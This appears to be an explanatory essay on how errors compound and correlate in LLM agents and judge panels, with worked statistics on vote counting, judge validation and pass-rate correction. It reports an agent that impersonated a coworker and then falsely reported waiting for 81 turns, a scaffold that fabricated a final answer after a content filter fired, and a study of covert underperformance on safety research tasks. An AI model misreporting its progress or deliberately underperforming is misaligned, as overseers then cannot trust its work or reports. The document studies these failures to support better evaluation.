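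Longer tasks can also make individual steps harder. Zhao asked two open reasoning models to carry out the same first steps, either alone or as the first half of a task twice as long. In all four experiments, the models were less accurate on those steps in the longer task. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of the drop.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports a similar effect. The share of runs in which the model GLM-4.5 Air failed before finishing the first subtask rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones. Earlier subtasks can't have caused those failures. The paper also argues that success falls faster than the formula predicts, but its results are mixed. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, which predicts 33% on tasks four times as long, but its actual rate was lower, at 22.2%. The average over all ten models was 76.3% on short tasks, which predicts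 roughly 34% on the long ones, but the actual average was higher, at 50.5%.

A single error can also persist through the rest of a task. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. All 81 turns followed from one mistake, so it would make no sense to treat them as independent chances of failure.

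Wang and colleagues had Claude read the logs of 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and trace each failure to its origin. The typical error entered 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of runs, something in the log contradicted the error before the end, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on the contradiction. A component flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but none of the responses removed the error. This last result is partly due to sampling only failed runs, since a run in which an agent repaired its mistake would probably have succeeded and been excluded.

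Some failures came from the scaffold. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, a provider's content filter stopped the model in charge, and the scaffold then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. Wang and colleagues found these cases with a text search, so the count doesn't depend on Claude's reading of the logs.

### Counting votes

Builders often try to catch errors by asking several judges and taking the majority verdict. Suppose five judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

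10(0.8³)(0.2²) + 5(0.8⁴)(0.2) + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94.

If the five always err together, the majority is right 80% of the time, and four of the calls are wasted.

Judges on real panels share some errors but not all. Suppose every judge gets the same 10% of questions wrong, and on the rest each is independently right 89% of the time. Each judge is then right on about 80% of all questions, and a majority vote of five judges is right on about 89%. Adding more judges could not raise the majority's score above 90%.

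A common summary of this loss is the effective number of votes,

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. It gives the number of independent judges whose average score would be as steady as the panel's. In the last example ρ is 0.44, so the five judges are worth 5/(1 + 4 × 0.44), or about 1.8 votes. As n grows, n_eff approaches 1/ρ, which here is about 2.3.

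*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how correlated errors were among nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and their answers were compared with the majority opinion of 100 people. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. The panel was 72% accurate, while Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached 94%. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

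The first four rows of the table come from Kohli and the last from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026).

| Task | Models | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between two sentences | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| The same task, other sentences | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Choosing the better of two answers | 9 | 92.7% | 95.5% |
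| Questions on Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

Comparing a panel with the best single model is a little unfair to the panel, because a builder can identify that model only by testing all of them on labelled examples. A panel can also outperform every one of its judges. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 combinations of model and prompt did so, even though their votes were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones.

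Weighting the votes more cleverly didn't help much. The best stable method Kohli tried closed 11% of the gap to independent judges on one task and less on the others. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456.

Sets of models with the same average error correlation can also differ in how often every model is wrong at once, which is the worst case. Suppose three models each get two of four questions wrong. If the first misses questions 1 and 2, the second 1 and 3, and the third 1 and 4, all three fail on question 1. If the third misses 2 and 3 instead, they never all fail on the same question. Each pair shares exactly one error in both cases, so the correlations are identical.

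*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measures the share of questions that every model gets wrong. Any method that picks one of the models' answers, including a vote, fails on those questions. Among 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the share was 5.2% (17 of 330 competition mathematics problems), more than twice what the correlations between pairs of models predicted. Because the count is so small, the true share could be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

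Chen also tried four methods of predicting from the question which model would answer correctly, but none reliably improved on always using the best model. In one, GPT-5-mini read a description of each model's strengths and then chose the same model for every question.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Two accurate models will often agree even if their errors are independent, because both are usually right. A measure of shared errors has to subtract this chance agreement. One such measure, error consistency, applies Cohen's kappa to whether each model's answers are right or wrong. For models with accuracies a₁ and a₂, the agreement expected by chance is a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂). If both models are 90% accurate, this is 0.82. If they are both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, their error consistency is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

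Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, improved this measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probability that each model gives to each option. They used it to compare each of 130 models with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

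Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used a simpler measure: how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one set of exam questions with three wrong options each, pairs of the 71 models tested did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. On a harder set, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, but accuracy was still related to agreement after accounting for company.

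Shared mistakes distort judging too. A judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer itself, so the judges in this study overrated models weaker than themselves. Goel and colleagues found that judges also gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was ten points more accurate. Excluding a model from judging its own output, the usual precaution against self-preference, doesn't prevent this bias.

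Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, challenge both studies. If some questions are easy and others hard, models will succeed and fail together even if they have nothing else in common. When they allowed for the difficulty of each question, most of the extra agreement disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' answers, so if every model in the sample shares a misconception, the question looks hard and the shared error no longer counts as extra agreement. For the same reason, OpenAI's models seemed independent of one another when they were the only ones included, but similarities reappeared as other developers' models were added.

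When most judges on a panel make the same mistake, the panel is wrong whatever the cause, but the cause affects the remedy. A judge from another developer might correct a misconception that comes from similar training, but it will probably fail on a question that is hard for every model. A wrong answer key also makes models appear to share an error, because all those that answer correctly are marked wrong.

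Stronger models probably do make more similar errors on exam questions, though nobody has established how much of this comes from their training. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) seems to show the opposite on common-sense traps, where weaker models had the most similar failures and Claude Opus 4.7 the least. However, its measure doesn't adjust for accuracy, so a model that rarely fails may score as less similar because it has few failures to share.

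### A bias that a panel can't average out

Judges can also share a bias that people lack. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, collected 2,500 responses from 25 models. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the responses for qualities such as verbosity, meaning unrequested elaboration, with each judge skipping those from its own developer's models. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the responses.

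The judges' average verbosity rating for each model correlated at 0.87 with the number of words the model wrote, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. The judges seem to have rated verbosity mostly by word count, whereas people may accept a long answer if the length is useful.

Noise probably explains part of that gap. When Contreras split the human ratings at random, the estimated reliability of the verbosity scores was only 0.31. Scores that noisy can't be expected to correlate with any other measure at more than √0.31, or about 0.56. Correcting for this would raise the correlation of 0.44 to about 0.79, so the difference between the two groups may be much smaller than in the raw figures.

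A second result comes from a questionnaire in which the models described themselves. On responsiveness, which covers adapting to the user and engaging with the request, their self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. The correlation with the judges' ratings remained after allowing for length and formatting. Contreras calls the evidence for a shared component "suggestive, not established", which seems right for 25 models and a p-value of 0.04.

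A panel can't remove a bias that all its judges share, because averaging reduces only the independent noise in their scores. If that noise is about one point per judge, averaging nine judges reduces it to about a third of a point. But if every judge adds half a point for a long answer, the average for that answer is also half a point too high. The judges will also agree closely, so a builder who checks only their agreement will conclude that the panel is reliable. Comparing the scores with human ratings could reveal the bias.

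### One misunderstanding in three roles

A system might use the same model to plan, do the work and judge the result. On Monday 2 March, the manager of a bicycle-hire company tells such a system, "Cancel all bookings for the bikes with faulty brakes from next Friday." The manager means 6 March, but the model reads "next Friday" as 13 March.

| Role | What it receives | What it does |
|---|---|---|
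| Planner | The manager's message | Writes the step "cancel bookings from 13 March" and a test that none remain after that date |
| Worker | The step and the booking records | Cancels the right bookings for that date, and passes over a workshop note: "unsafe, withdraw by 6 March" |
| Test program | The updated records | Finds no bookings from 13 March onwards and passes the result |
| Judge | The message and the worker's report | Also reads "next Friday" as 13 March, and approves |

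Customers ride the faulty bikes for another week. As with VeriMAP, a test that the planner wrote can't catch the planner's own misreading.

Suppose the model misreads such requests 20% of the time. If the judge's reading were independent of the planner's, both would be wrong 4% of the time. If the same model reads the phrase the same way in both roles, the error gets through 20% of the time, and the judge's approval gives the manager false confidence.

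### Which remedy catches which error

The obvious remedy is a judge from another developer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how much this can help. If two checkers wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two checkers each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both will accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that figure to 8.2%, while keeping the correlation at 0.36 and lowering both error rates to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. Replacing one checker with a less accurate model from another family could therefore make the system worse, even if their errors are less correlated.

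Gorbett and colleagues measured the two correlations in this example, one for pairs of models from the same family and one for pairs from different families, by reading verdicts from the hidden states of 15 open models. Pairs from the same family jointly accepted 9.8% of false claims, and pairs from different families 8.9%. When the hidden states were read another way, pairs from different families did slightly worse. Kohli's three most strongly correlated pairs of judges also came from different companies, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

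Other remedies catch other kinds of error.

| Remedy | Errors it can catch | Errors it misses | In the booking example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the same model again | Slips that vary from call to call | Anything the model gets wrong nearly every time | Probably misses the wrong date |
| Ask a different model | Mistakes peculiar to the first model | Misconceptions common to both | May read the phrase either way |
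| Give the checker other information | Conflicts with logs and records | Errors that leave no trace there | Catches it from the workshop's note |
| Run an exact check | Any breach of a written condition | A condition that is itself wrong | Passes the wrong date |
| Ask a person | Misread intentions, and biases common to models | Errors the person can't see or doesn't notice | Catches it if the manager sees "13 March" |

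Changing the information often seems more promising than changing the model, because the failed runs often already contained evidence against the error. In Wang and colleagues' study, Claude judged that most failures could have been caught by an independent judge that read the unused evidence, a written agreement on the task at the start, or a fresh check of the files and services involved. Returning the agent to an earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of 95 runs, mostly because the fault lay in a plan or rule that the agent would have followed again. Nobody has rerun the tasks with these remedies, so this remains a judgement.

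Asking two models about both a claim and its opposite takes little compute and reveals some of the errors they share. If both models accept "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72", they share an error, and the scaffold can detect it without being told which claim is true. The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. Gorbett and colleagues found that contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in models' written answers, depending on the dataset.

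People are useful partly because their errors differ more from one another than the models' errors do. Kohli estimated that ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the sentence tasks, about twice as many as the nine models. That estimate treats the people as interchangeable and compares them with the majority opinion of their own group, which probably makes them look better than they are.

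### Many organisations, one supplier

Errors can also combine across companies. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh use "cascade" for effects that build up as one component's output becomes the next one's input. In their invented example, an employee tells a company's support chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside service classifies the case as a mental health crisis, another model writes a crisis response, and the system files a formal report.

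Each component may have worked as its maker intended. The classifier might have passed every test on single messages, and the added history could have caused its error. Different organisations run the database, the classifier and the model, and each usually sees only its own part. Neumann and Singh conclude that auditors need to test combinations of components as well as the parts. They offer an argument and examples but do not measure how often cascades occur.

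When many companies use the same model, their failures also coincide. Suppose each of 100 companies has a 1% chance in any week that its model mishandles some new kind of request. With independent models, about one company fails in a typical week, and the others can take its customers. If all 100 use one supplier's model and fail together, no company fails in most weeks, but all of them fail about once every two years. The average number of failures is the same. However, with a shared supplier, one correction can repair every system.

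Hiring is the best-studied case. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, fewer than 1% would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none, though some of them may have been unsuitable. If all 20 firms had used the same ranking from one model, 75% would have received none.

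Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that this makes a shared algorithm unfair. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten go without a job however the firms rank them. They think a stronger objection is that a shared algorithm loses information, because firms with different algorithms can correct one another's mistakes and are more likely to try unusual candidates. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), as summarised in *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), found that everyone adopting the same algorithm can leave society worse off even if it is more accurate than any firm's alternative.

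In Kim and colleagues' simulation of a job market, firms were least likely to hire the best applicants when they all used the same language model. They did best when each used a recent model from a different company. Those models' errors were more alike than those of randomly chosen models, but their greater accuracy made up for this.

The argument about a fixed number of jobs doesn't apply to errors such as missed brake faults, because one company's missing a fault doesn't help another company succeed. Using several suppliers may not help when their models overlook the same things. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) compared shopping recommendations by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which tended to recommend different brands but leave out the same ones. A shopper who asks both may therefore get two different lists that both omit a small manufacturer.

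## Measuring a component's errors and allowing for them

An estimate of how errors combine is only as accurate as the error rates it uses. Published rates for a model seldom hold for another prompt, scaffold and set of inputs, so a builder has to measure them on their own system.

### A validation procedure

Suppose the bicycle-hire company has a chatbot that answers customers and a model judge that passes or fails each answer. The company could validate the judge in five steps.

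1. Define the decision. Failed answers go to staff before the customer sees them. Passing a wrong answer about brakes costs far more than sending staff a good one.
2. Sample from the inputs the judge will meet. The company draws answers at random from recent conversations, including the long ones.
3. Get expert labels. Two mechanics label each answer without seeing the judge's verdict, then settle their disagreements.
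4. Measure both kinds of error. Sensitivity, another name for the true-positive rate, is the share of right answers that the judge passes. Specificity is the share of wrong answers that it fails.
5. Repeat the measurement after any change to the model, the prompt or the inputs.

The fourth step often needs more labels than people expect. If 5% of answers are wrong, a random sample of 200 contains about ten wrong ones. If a judge marks nine of those ten as wrong, its true specificity could be between about 60% and 98%. Adding more answers that the judge has marked wrong would inflate the specificity estimate, because the judge already catches those errors. Customer complaints are a better source of extra wrong answers.

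*AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, includes a small validation of this kind. Its judge decided whether an agent had held back from a task. Three people labelled 200 responses, and all three agreed on 91.5% of them. The judge differed from their majority on four responses, each time reporting an abstention where the majority saw none. It missed none of the roughly 64 real abstentions, but with so few cases the true miss rate could be about 5%.

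The researchers had also revised the judge's instructions, for example to count an agent that blocks one risky step but completes the safe ones. A builder who revises a prompt after reading the judge's mistakes should test the final version on new items, because the prompt has been fitted to the old ones.

### Why convenient test data mislead

The easiest items to collect are often the easiest to judge. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examined an ordering agent for a Singapore coffee brand, using generated conversations of five to nine customer turns. Reviewers read the full transcripts and compared their findings with those of the system's automatic quality check. In one batch, the check caught two of nine recurring problems. In another, it flagged none of 100 conversations, although the reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

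The judge caught problems visible in a single reply, such as the wrong language, more easily than problems spread over several turns. In one conversation, a customer asked what was in the cart, mentioned a dairy allergy and then told the agent to confirm the order anyway. The agent's last reply can look fine unless the judge compares it with the cart. A test on single replies would have made the judge look much better than it was.

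The judge's failure to notice bugs was only part of the problem. Across 220 conversations, it wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125. Of those notes, 114 described faults in the cart or in how the agent confirmed orders, but the rubric had only three categories, and 113 of the 114 were filed under "brand voice". The check that could block a release did not use the judge's scores, only crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules. Measuring the judge alone would not have revealed this, so a validation also has to check whether each verdict leads to the action it is supposed to trigger.

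The labels used to test a judge can come from another model. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored 15 of 54 code directories, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. The paper lists this as a weakness. If the judge and the labelling model make the same mistake, the test counts the mistake as agreement.

Even on a representative sample with human labels, how often a judge agrees with people isn't enough to show how far off its scores are. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a judge with agreement r can overstate or understate a system's score by as much as 1 − r. At 85% agreement that is 15 points in either direction, so the judge could rank two systems wrongly even if their true scores were almost 30 points apart.

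### Correcting a measured pass rate

Knowing both error rates allows the company to correct the judge's pass rate. If a share θ of the answers is right, the judge passes

observed rate = sensitivity · θ + (1 − specificity) · (1 − θ).

The first term counts right answers that pass and the second counts wrong ones that slip through. Solving for θ gives

θ = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

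Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for model judges. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity as its main example. If that judge passes 80% of the chatbot's answers, the corrected estimate is (0.8 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.5/0.6, or 83%.

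The raw pass rate is too low here because the judge fails some right answers. For a bad chatbot, the rate would be too high. A chatbot that is right only 10% of the time would get a pass rate of 36%, mostly from wrong answers that the judge passes. The two kinds of error cancel out only when 75% of the answers are right.

The corrected figure is also much less certain than it looks. Suppose the judge scores 1,000 answers, and the company estimated the judge's error rates from 200 labelled answers, about 167 of them right and 33 wrong. The 95% margin of error around the corrected figure of 83% is about 8.7 percentage points. Judging more answers would barely reduce it, because most of the uncertainty comes from having so few labelled answers.

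If the company had used only the 200 labels to estimate the chatbot's accuracy, the margin would have been 5.2 points. Lee and colleagues work out when the correction beats using the labels directly. For a judge whose sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85%, and even then the correction's advantage depends on how often the system is right. None of the seven judges they checked against this condition met it on Chatbot Arena, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker judges. On AlpacaEval, another set of chatbot comparisons, even the small GPT-4.1-mini met it.

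The correction is therefore most useful when a builder can reuse one set of labels many times. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether different reviewers had made similar points. It measured the model's error rates on 164 labelled pairs (sensitivity 87.1%, specificity 96.8%) and used them to correct the results for 65,704 pairs. This assumes that the error rates are the same across all the pairs. The specificity estimate also rests on only three errors in 94 pairs, and it strongly affects the result when similar pairs are rare. For example, if the model judged 5% of pairs to be similar, the corrected figure would be about 2%.

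A judge that does no better than guessing can't be corrected, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes, because the fraction's denominator is then zero or negative. The coffee brand's quality check is the extreme case. It flagged nothing, so the formula gives 0/0 and the true number of defects could be anything.

### When the judge errs differently on two systems

Reusing error rates is riskier when a builder compares two systems. Suppose chatbots A and B are both right 80% of the time, and the judge passes 90% of the correct answers from each. B's wrong answers are more persuasive, so the judge rejects only 50% of them, compared with 70% of A's. It therefore passes 78% of A's answers and 82% of B's. Correcting both figures with the error rates measured on A gives 80% for A and 87% for B, which widens B's false lead from four points to nearly seven.

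Judges make this kind of error when they don't know the answer themselves. For example, if a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions, it might get 84 right and 16 wrong. Chatbot A gets the same 84 right and five more, and chatbot B gets the 84 and ten more. The judge passes every answer that matches its own, including wrong ones, so A scores 95 and B scores 90, although A got 89 right and B got 94. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge like this reverses the ranking of any set of systems that correctly answer every question the judge gets right.

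In Fiedler (2026), *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on real biology questions, but raw scores from Mistral Large as the judge put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting the scores with one set of judge error rates for both models made the estimate worse. It put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% range of 19 to 49 that excluded the true difference.

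Fiedler recommends checking J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, for each system before trusting a correction. A perfect judge has a J of 1, and guessing gives 0. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's biology answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, a gap easily large enough to warn against using one correction for both. But the check can miss a bad correction. On mathematics questions, the two values were close enough for chance to explain the gap, yet the shared correction gave Qwen a lead of 8.9 points when the models were practically tied.

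Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence in biology, but the range was then −64 to +53 points. In such cases, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of looking for the estimator with the most favourable result.

### Combining many model labels with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference avoids shared error rates by starting from human labels on the system under test. The judge scores those labelled outputs as well as a large number of unlabelled ones. In the weighted version,

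estimate = H + λ · (J_all − J_lab),

where H is the human pass rate on the labelled outputs, J_lab is the judge's pass rate on the same outputs, J_all is its pass rate on the unlabelled ones, and λ is a weight.

Suppose people pass 83% of 200 labelled answers, while the judge passes 78% of those and 80% of 1,000 others. The judge's lower rate on the labelled answers suggests they were slightly harder than the others, so the human figure should rise a little. Setting λ to 1 adds the full two-point difference, which gives an estimate of 85%, while setting it to 0 leaves the estimate at the human figure of 83%.

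The best weight depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow people's. For the judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, it is about 0.43, which gives an estimate of 83.9% and reduces the margin of error from 5.2 points to 4.4. A useless judge gets a weight near zero, so it does little harm to the estimate.

In Fiedler's biology comparison, only this method correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, about three times the true figure. It also needs a new random sample of labels for every system. Lee and colleagues show that the basic version becomes biased if the share of right answers differs between the labelled outputs and the rest. The error-rate correction does not have this problem.

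Dorner and colleagues worked out how many labels any such method can save. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones, n labels can do the work of at most

n / (1 − ρ²)

labels. In the chatbot example ρ² is 0.31, so 200 labels are worth about 290. The main result concerns judges that are no more accurate than the system they evaluate. In that case ρ² can't exceed one half, so even unlimited model verdicts can at best halve the number of human labels needed.

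If a system is right 95% of the time, a judge that errs on 5% of the system's answers makes as many mistakes as there are failures to find.

The limit is mathematically proven, so newer models can't overturn it, but they can fall outside its conditions. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the system it judges could cut the labels needed to as little as a quarter, and this may be achievable where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, as is sometimes the case. In the 2024 experiments with right-or-wrong verdicts, the savings exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. A company that uses a strong model to judge a small, cheap chatbot can therefore hope for larger savings than a laboratory testing its newest model.

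### Choosing which outputs to label

Dorner and colleagues' limit applies to labels drawn at random. *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges* examines how many expert labels are enough to assess a judge and whether a builder can choose them better than at random. In the method from *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026), several other models first score every output. The program then draws 20 random subsets of the outputs and keeps the one where the judge's agreement with those models is closest to its agreement with them on the full set. Experts label only that subset.

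Across 15 datasets, this reduced the error in estimating how well a judge agrees with people by 18.7% compared with random choice, and it reached the same accuracy with 32.5% fewer labels. On a set of medical texts, it saved up to about $1,040. The gain depends on how well the other models predict where the judge and people differ. If all the models share a blind spot, the method won't direct the experts to it. The estimate is also no longer guaranteed to be unbiased, so the method is better suited to choosing between candidate judges than to producing a figure for publication.

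### Deciding only where the component has been tested

A builder can also let the component decide only when its confidence is above a threshold, and pass all other cases on. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) sets the threshold using about 500 human-labelled comparisons. The program starts with the threshold at the highest confidence and lowers it in steps, each time calculating a plausible upper limit on the true error rate for cases above it. The program stops before that limit exceeds the target error rate.

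Suppose the target is an error rate of at most 10%. If the judge was wrong on 8 of 100 labelled cases above a threshold, the true rate could plausibly be almost 13%, so that threshold fails. If it was wrong on 40 of 500, the observed rate is still 8%, but the highest plausible true rate is just under 10%, so the threshold passes.

To estimate the judge's confidence, the researchers prompted it several times with example labels, from different annotators where available, and averaged the resulting probabilities. Mistral 7B judged each pair first. Pairs on which its confidence was too low went to GPT-3.5, and any still unresolved went to GPT-4. The table compares this cascade with GPT-4 alone over 1,000 random splits of the data. Coverage is the share of pairs that got a verdict.

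| Method | Chatbot answers: coverage | Runs reaching 85% agreement | Summaries: coverage | Runs reaching 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges everything | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, threshold from the observed error rate | 60.9% | 54.4% | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Cascade, threshold from the upper limit | 63.2% | 91.0% | 55.7% | 90.8% |

On chatbot answers, the cascade's verdicts agreed with people 85.8% of the time on average, compared with 78.5% for GPT-4 judging everything with the same prompts. GPT-4 gave only 17.5% of the cascade's verdicts. The models are old, but the mistake in the second row does not depend on the model. A threshold that just meets the target on the labelled data misses it on new data about half the time.

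In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) showed each judge a pair of answers in both orders and used the averaged probability as the judge's confidence when deciding which verdicts to accept. With a 10% limit on the error rate, the accepted verdicts disagreed with people 9.7% to 9.9% of the time. The method accepted up to 2.4 times as many verdicts as simpler methods under the same limit.

SCOPE gets part of that coverage from a weaker guarantee. Jung and colleagues' method should meet the target for at least 90% of the labelled samples a builder might draw. SCOPE meets it on average over such samples, which is also how the false-alarm thresholds for anomaly detectors work. SCOPE would accept the threshold with 8 errors in 100. A builder who will label one set and rely on it for a year probably wants the stricter guarantee.

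These methods work best when more confident verdicts are also more often right. In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4's agreement with people didn't always rise with two common measures of confidence, including the one from *Trust or Escalate*. They trained a small network to rank verdicts by how likely people were to agree with them, and this met the target more often.

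Cases below the threshold can go to a second mode of evaluation before any go to a person. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), this gave more coverage than abstaining while keeping errors within the target. Some cases will still need a person. If a cascade covers 63% of cases and no other automated step follows it, a company with 10,000 verdicts a month would need people for 3,700 of them.

A detector can meet an overall error limit and still make the errors that matter most. If 2% of customers' messages report a dangerous fault, a detector that always confidently returns "no" is right 98% of the time but misses every fault. The company should set separate limits for "yes" and "no". Dorner and colleagues also warn that abstaining can bias comparisons. If the judge abstains mostly on hard questions and the company leaves those out of the pass rate, a chatbot that is good at hard questions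 gets no credit for them.

### After the model, the prompt or the inputs change

A measured error rate applies only to the version of the judge that was tested. When the judge's model or prompt changes, the company can rerun it on the old labelled answers and measure the rates again at almost no cost. Fiedler notes that practitioners' guides already recommend this. When the chatbot changes, the old answers no longer represent the ones the judge will grade, so people have to label new ones.

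*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* warned in 2023 that absolute scores are likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes. A rule such as "send the answer if it scores at least 4" may therefore let through many more answers after the judge is updated, even if it still ranks them in the same order.

Published measurements also go out of date. Soumik showed five judges pairs of identical answers and found almost no preference for either position, although earlier studies had treated position as a major bias. Identical answers are an easy test, since a judge can call a tie, but a builder relying on the older studies could have spent effort on the wrong problem. Measurements of judges trained for the job go out of date too. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) treat these judges' ability to cope with newer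 models' answers and with unfamiliar questions as separate things to test.

Changes in the inputs are harder to notice because nobody at the company made them. The judge's sensitivity and specificity may stay the same if the chatbot only gets more questions wrong, but a new kind of question, such as one about electric bikes, can change both. Jung and colleagues tested a moderate shift, in which the answers came from models missing from the labelled data. Coverage fell slightly, but the method still met its target in more than 90% of runs.

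The simplest protection is to keep checking a random sample of verdicts, including confident ones. If staff check 50 a week and usually find about two errors, finding eight in one week would be a strong sign that something has changed.

### Tests that need no labels

Some faults can be found without labels, because certain changes to an input shouldn't affect the verdict. The company could reword "could injure a rider" as "could hurt the person riding" and run both prompts on the same 1,000 messages. If 60 verdicts (6%) differ, the prompts' average error rate is at least half that (3%), as in Sternlicht and colleagues' comparison of prompts for judging research ideas.

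The tests for position and formatting bias don't need labels either. Soumik cites the JudgeSense benchmark, which tested nine judges on prompts that were worded differently but had the same meaning. In pairwise tasks, eight of the nine tended to pick the first answer regardless of its content.

Wording can affect a component's work as well as its verdicts. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI found that the quality of a model's work varied with how the task was framed.

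These tests are cheap enough to run every day, so the company can use them to notice an unannounced model update. It can keep a fixed set of unlabelled messages and count how many verdicts differ from the day before. It first needs to know how much the verdicts normally vary. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, rerunning an unchanged set of tests usually moved the result by one case at most, so a much larger jump would be a reason to run the labelled set again.
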